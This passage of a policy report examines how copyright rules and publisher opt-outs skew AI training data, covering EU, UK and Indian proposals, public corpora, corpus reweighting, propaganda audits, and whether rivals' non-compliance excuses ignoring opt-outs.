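The European Parliament has asked for something similar. Its legal affairs committee's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) would keep a model off the EU market if its developer had not observed EU copyright law, even when training took place elsewhere. Parliament adopted a resolution in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The resolution would apply EU copyright law regardless of where training happened, as Jacobacci's *European Parliament adopts resolution on copyright and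 generative AI* confirms. But it has no immediate legal effect, and Communia's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) calls the text incoherent. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission answers many of Parliament's requests but not this one.

A rule like this would mainly reduce selection among developers. A company that trained in Virginia and one that trained in Paris would owe European publishers the same duties if both sold to Europeans. But the rule would not bring back withdrawn text, and it would remove that text from models that now learn from it. The British version might skew the training data further, because UK law generally requires permission for each work, which propagandists would give for free and newspapers would negotiate over. Kidron expects enforcement to create a more active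 licensing market, which could bring much of the journalism back into training data, but mostly for developers that can pay.

Foreign open-weight models would be the hardest to control. A ban could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, as Italy found with DeepSeek, so it would miss people who run the model on their own computers. However, most people use a large model through an app or a company that hosts it, and a ban on making the model available could cover a European host.

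Regulators would also struggle to find out what a model had trained on. Kidron's disclosure rules depend on honest answers, and Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that no tools exist to verify that a developer's filtering kept protected works out. The committee proposes that if a developer failed to disclose its sources fully, a court should presume that it had used the rightholder's work unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer that hid its data would then be more likely to lose in court, which would make infringement riskier. But the presumption would also hurt volunteers who had kept poor records of a lawful corpus.

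### Payment without a veto

In December 2025, a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on protected works without permission if they paid. Rightholders could not withhold their works from training. Under the scheme described in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a developer could use any work to which it had lawful access, and would pay a percentage of the revenue from the resulting AI systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which courts could review. A single non-profit formed by rightholders would collect the money and pass it to a separate body for each class of works, such as music. Creators who belonged to none of these bodies could still get paid if they registered their works.

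The Indian committee's reasons cover both kinds of selection. The committee warns that refusals leave gaps in the data that could bias AI systems. It also argues that voluntary licensing favours established companies, because they have already collected text that a newcomer would have to license.

A fee based on revenue would help small developers. If the rate were 1%, a company that earned $10 billion from its models would pay $100 million, and one that earned $1 million would pay $10,000. A developer that earned nothing from a free open model would owe nothing, so it could use the same newspapers as a large company, which ordinary licences rarely allow.

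Neither side had asked for this system. Most of the technology companies the committee consulted wanted an exception with no opt-out, and all the content industry representatives wanted voluntary licences. Nasscom, India's technology trade association and a member of the committee, dissented and asked for an exception that would let owners of public web pages opt out in machine-readable form. The proposal may be stalling. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that a second paper, due by February, had still not appeared in October.

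The most serious drawback is that creators would lose control. A royalty does not help a novelist who objects to AI on principle, or a Māori community that wants to decide who may use its elders' words. The European Parliament's committee insists that rightholders must stay free to refuse, and opposes a global licence for a flat-rate payment. The Indian committee argues, however, that opt-outs give small creators little control. Many don't know they can opt out, cannot check whether developers obeyed, and cannot take back their text once copies without the owner's details have spread.

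That reply shows that control is weak today, but not that people would be content to give it up for money. One compromise would keep the veto for material that people withhold for reasons other than price, such as private posts and Indigenous recordings. The lawful-access requirement already protects an archive that a community keeps offline, but not a story the community has posted on a public website.

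If the organisation divided the money by word count, it would reward whoever published most, and a propaganda network could register a million articles to claim a larger share. Paying each creator the same amount would avoid that, but a daily reporter would then receive no more than someone who had written one poem.

### Broad exceptions with liability for outputs

A government could instead let developers train on anything they can lawfully access without paying, and hold them responsible when a model's answers copy a protected work. Japan and Singapore already come close to allowing such training. In the Meta-funded brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga points out that creators keep their rights over outputs even where training is free, and doubts that the training stage is the best place to protect them.

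Such an exception would reduce the distortion by removing the right that causes it. Reputable newsrooms could no longer take their articles out of lawful corpora by editing robots.txt, so the ratio of misinformation to reputable news should fall. Publishers could still put articles behind a paywall. Well-known newspapers with loyal subscribers can do this more easily than small sites, and propagandists don't want to. If many newspapers did this, the skew would return and the public would lose access to their articles. Publishers would have less reason to use paywalls under the Indian proposal, because they would be paid for open articles.

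The effect of a copyright exception on developers depends on how many countries adopt it. If only one does, its developers gain an advantage over those in stricter countries, but the advantage disappears if most large countries follow. The exception would not change privacy law, so developers could still face different rules on people's posts.

The main problem with the alternative, permission for every work, is that developers would have to find and ask millions of people, whose refusals would skew the training corpus. Biga argues that it would also create a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many owners hold a veto that nobody can use the resource. This happens when a project needs everyone's agreement. If each of 100 owners independently agrees with 99% probability, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A training corpus doesn't need everyone's agreement, because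 a developer can drop a refusing owner's pages and train on the rest.

Creators can object that liability for outputs covers only recognisable copying, so novelists would have no claim over the flood of competing novels that Judge Chhabria worried about. Supporters can reply, as Judge Alsup did, that copyright does not protect writers from competition, but earlier competitors did not need to copy millions of books. Taxing AI companies to fund new writing could reduce writers' losses without giving anyone a veto, though it would make this proposal similar to India's.

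Britain proposed a middle course, an exception with an opt-out, and then dropped it. According to Wiggin, only 3% of respondents to a public consultation supported it, while 81% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most responses came from the creative industries and that many repeated template letters, so these figures are a poor guide to public opinion. They do suggest that a government would face fierce opposition if it proposed an exception without an opt-out.

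### International alignment

If countries had the same rules on AI training, developers would have no legal reason to train in one country instead of another. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that South Korea's official guidelines require permission for AI training, while neighbouring Japan allows training without it. The UK government expects most training to take place where the rules are most permissive, though it says other factors will also influence developers.

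Almost any shared rule on training data would reduce the legal advantage some developers have over others, provided countries enforced it. The choice of rule would determine which texts models are trained on. A worldwide duty to honour opt-outs would extend the loss of reputable news to every lawful model, while a worldwide copyright exception for training would restore much of that news.

Better technical standards for opt-outs could also leave compliant models with less information about the news. The European Commission is studying a registry in which rightholders could record their refusals along with a digital fingerprint of each work, a code that lets software recognise copies on other sites. The registry would make opt-outs far more reliable, but it would also remove many of the republished articles through which withdrawn reporting now gets back into training data.

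Governments may never agree, because each wants the others to adopt its own rule. The US has asked G20 countries to accept a fair use principle. The European Parliament's committee also favours a global framework, but wants European law protected from outside political pressure. Agreement among a few countries might be enough, since only a few have the chips and electricity for the largest training runs. But those countries include the US and China, which have accused each other's companies of stealing from their models.

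### Public corpora

Governments can also pay for text and share it with any developer. The Norwegian project showed that a national library can bring publishers and researchers together, and that newspapers and books improve models in a small language. A public corpus would be more useful if the government bought rights that let every developer train on it, including those building open models.

A government could afford to license a corpus of books in a small language. At the $2,500 a book that HarperCollins's deal offered authors, 10,000 books would cost $25 million, before any payment to publishers. A company may not think that worthwhile for a language with a few hundred thousand speakers, but a government might. The corpus would narrow the gap between developers by giving those that respect data rights lawful access to books that the others may already have.

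Existing schemes are more limited. Britain is supporting a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material. Wiggin says a working pilot was due by summer 2026. A marketplace saves developers from having to find owners, but they still have to pay. In October 2026 India's IT ministry launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The handbook may help developers use sensitive records, but it does not provide a library of cleared text.

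Such a corpus would be small beside trillions of tokens of English, but developers could add it to the text they already have. A few billion tokens of good Icelandic or Māori would be a large addition to their data in those languages.

The worry that a government would choose the viewpoints in a public corpus is harder to answer. In Belarus, a national corpus would probably contain even more state media than the web does. Democratic governments could also influence the selection. One safeguard is to start from legal deposit, under which national libraries receive a copy of nearly everything published in the country, so that no official has to pick newspapers one by one. This works only where independent publishers are free to publish. Some communities will also refuse to contribute, as Te Hiku might, and a public corpus that used their data anyway would repeat the problem it was meant to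 solve.

### What developers can do alone

A developer that honours opt-outs can correct the balance between sources by giving more weight to what remains. In the invented corpus from the start of this report, opt-outs cut source A from 80 million tokens to 36 million and source B from 20 million to 19.2 million. To restore the original mix, the developer gives each source the weight

w(g) = 1 / (1 − r(g))

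where r(g) is the fraction that opt-outs removed. Each remaining token of A gets a weight of 1/0.45, or about 2.22, and each token of B gets 1/0.96, or about 1.04. A then counts as 80 million tokens and B as 20 million, exactly as before. In practice, the model would read A's surviving pages a little more than twice. This should cost little performance. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text.

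Even with A's share restored to 80%, the mix of text within A may have changed a lot. Suppose 50 million of A's original tokens came from newsrooms with their own reporters and 30 million from sites that comment on the news. If the newsrooms withdrew 85% of their text and the commentary sites withdrew 5% of theirs, A would lose the same 44 million tokens.

| Source | Original share | After removal | After reweighting A and B |
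|---|---|---|---|
| A: newsrooms | 50.0% | 13.6% | 16.7% |
| A: commentary | 30.0% | 51.6% | 63.3% |
| B | 20.0% | 34.8% | 20.0% |

Reweighting has restored B's share but more than doubled the share of commentary. The developer could fix this by treating newsrooms as a separate source and repeating their pages almost seven times, but only if it knew that the two kinds of site differed. In the earlier pretraining formula, weights restore each source's share, p(g), but they can restore L(g), the average over that source's text, only if the surviving pages resemble the missing ones.

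Weighting cannot restore a fact or a voice that has disappeared from the data entirely, since any multiple of zero is zero. If k documents in A report a fact, and each has an independent 55% chance of removal, the chance of losing all of them is 0.55ᵏ. That is 55% for a fact in one document, 30% for two, 5% for five and about 0.25% for ten. A national election result would almost certainly survive. A council's decision to close a clinic, reported by one local newspaper, would more likely than not disappear, along with what the patients told the reporter. Real removals are not independent, because one publisher may withdraw everything it owns, so stories covered by only one company are at greater risk than stories covered by several.

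Developers can also audit a corpus for propaganda before training. Li and colleagues have published their collection of 118 million state media articles, which they built by matching web pages to 1,183 addresses of state media outlets. Developers could use it to measure how much of a corpus comes from government-controlled outlets in each language, then give that text less weight. Matching addresses would still miss copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state-coordinated text, so developers also have to search for shared phrases.

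Cleaning the training text does not protect a model that looks up articles when it answers. In a test on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that giving models articles from a country's state media moved their answers toward that country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. Developers therefore need to check the articles their models retrieve as well as the training text.

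Publishing the make-up of a corpus would let outsiders find skews that the developer had missed. The EU's training summaries already disclose some of this information for large developers. The European Commission asks smaller companies to list only the top 5% of the domains they crawled or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. It also recommends that developers tell rightholders on request whether they used pages from a particular domain. A table of token counts by language, country and type of publisher would be more useful than a list of domains for judging the balance of viewpoints. It would also reveal less about individual sources, which should make it easier for companies to accept.

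All these steps require someone to decide what the right mix is. The web was not a fair sample of human opinion before opt-outs, so there is no special moral reason to restore its earlier proportions. Giving left and right equal weight would exaggerate whichever side had fewer writers and leave out views that fit neither. The European Parliament's committee wants models to reflect the "full spectrum of press publications" and developers to respect refusals, but no model can reflect the full spectrum if some publications have refused.

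Restoring the earlier mix is practical because a developer only has to measure which sources left, without judging anyone's opinions. It can judge propaganda by who controls an outlet's editors and money instead of whether it likes the outlet's views. In either case, it should publish the weights it uses in the data mix so that critics can test alternatives. If developers choose different mixes, one company's mistake will not affect every model.

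Voluntary steps do little about selection among developers, because only careful companies would pay for the audits and extra work. The steps are still worth taking, since they would probably cost little compared with training.

### Whether others' non-compliance is an excuse

Uneven enforcement can also seem to justify giving up on data rights. If rivals will take a newspaper's archive anyway, a developer that leaves it out may only put itself at a disadvantage. This argument depends on an empirical claim, that abstaining changes nothing, and a moral claim, that using the data is acceptable in that case.

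The claim that a large developer changes nothing by abstaining from blocked data is too strong. When its crawler obeys robots.txt, publishers gain bargaining power. Some publishers blocked Anthropic's crawler to make the company negotiate, and Anthropic later paid AP for election results. Blocking would have achieved nothing if the crawler had ignored it. When the biggest companies obey robots.txt, they also help keep the web open, because publishers who couldn't rely on it would have more reason to put everything behind a login. Abstaining has bad effects too, including the loss of reputable news from the developer's models.

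The claim is also hard to reconcile with the fear of falling behind. A developer loses little by leaving out the withheld text if it hardly improves a model, as the experiments on opt-outs suggest. When the text is valuable, as books may be, its owners have more reason to expect payment.

Even if one developer's abstaining changed nothing, that might not excuse the copying. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits attacking a village of 100 people, each of whom has 100 beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from each villager. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, yet the whole village goes hungry. If a negligible effect excused each bandit, nobody would have done anything wrong. Developers who each copy an archive that others have already copied are in a similar position, although the newspaper loses control and possible income rather than the archive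 itself.

If two developers promise each other to honour opt-outs and one breaks the promise, the other may no longer owe its rival anything. But the writers who opted out were not part of that agreement, so they still have a claim against the second developer even if the first has stolen their work.

The case for taking part is stronger if abstaining would make the outcome worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who hates chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, even if accepting led to better results. A developer might similarly argue that it must ignore opt-outs so that a company with worse values doesn't win.

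Someone who cares only about results could accept that argument in principle, but it depends on three conditions that have not been shown to hold. Honouring opt-outs would have to set the developer back enough to change who leads, and the evidence suggests that chips and distillation matter much more. The developer would also have to be right that its own values are better, which it can hardly judge impartially. Finally, it would need to have no acceptable alternative, but it could license text, buy books or ask governments to bind its rivals to the same rules.

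The excuse is strongest when a request has no legal force and few others follow it, because a custom imposes weaker duties when hardly anyone observes it. Even then, a company that has publicly promised to obey robots.txt should keep its promise or openly withdraw it, since site owners may have relied on that promise when they left pages accessible.
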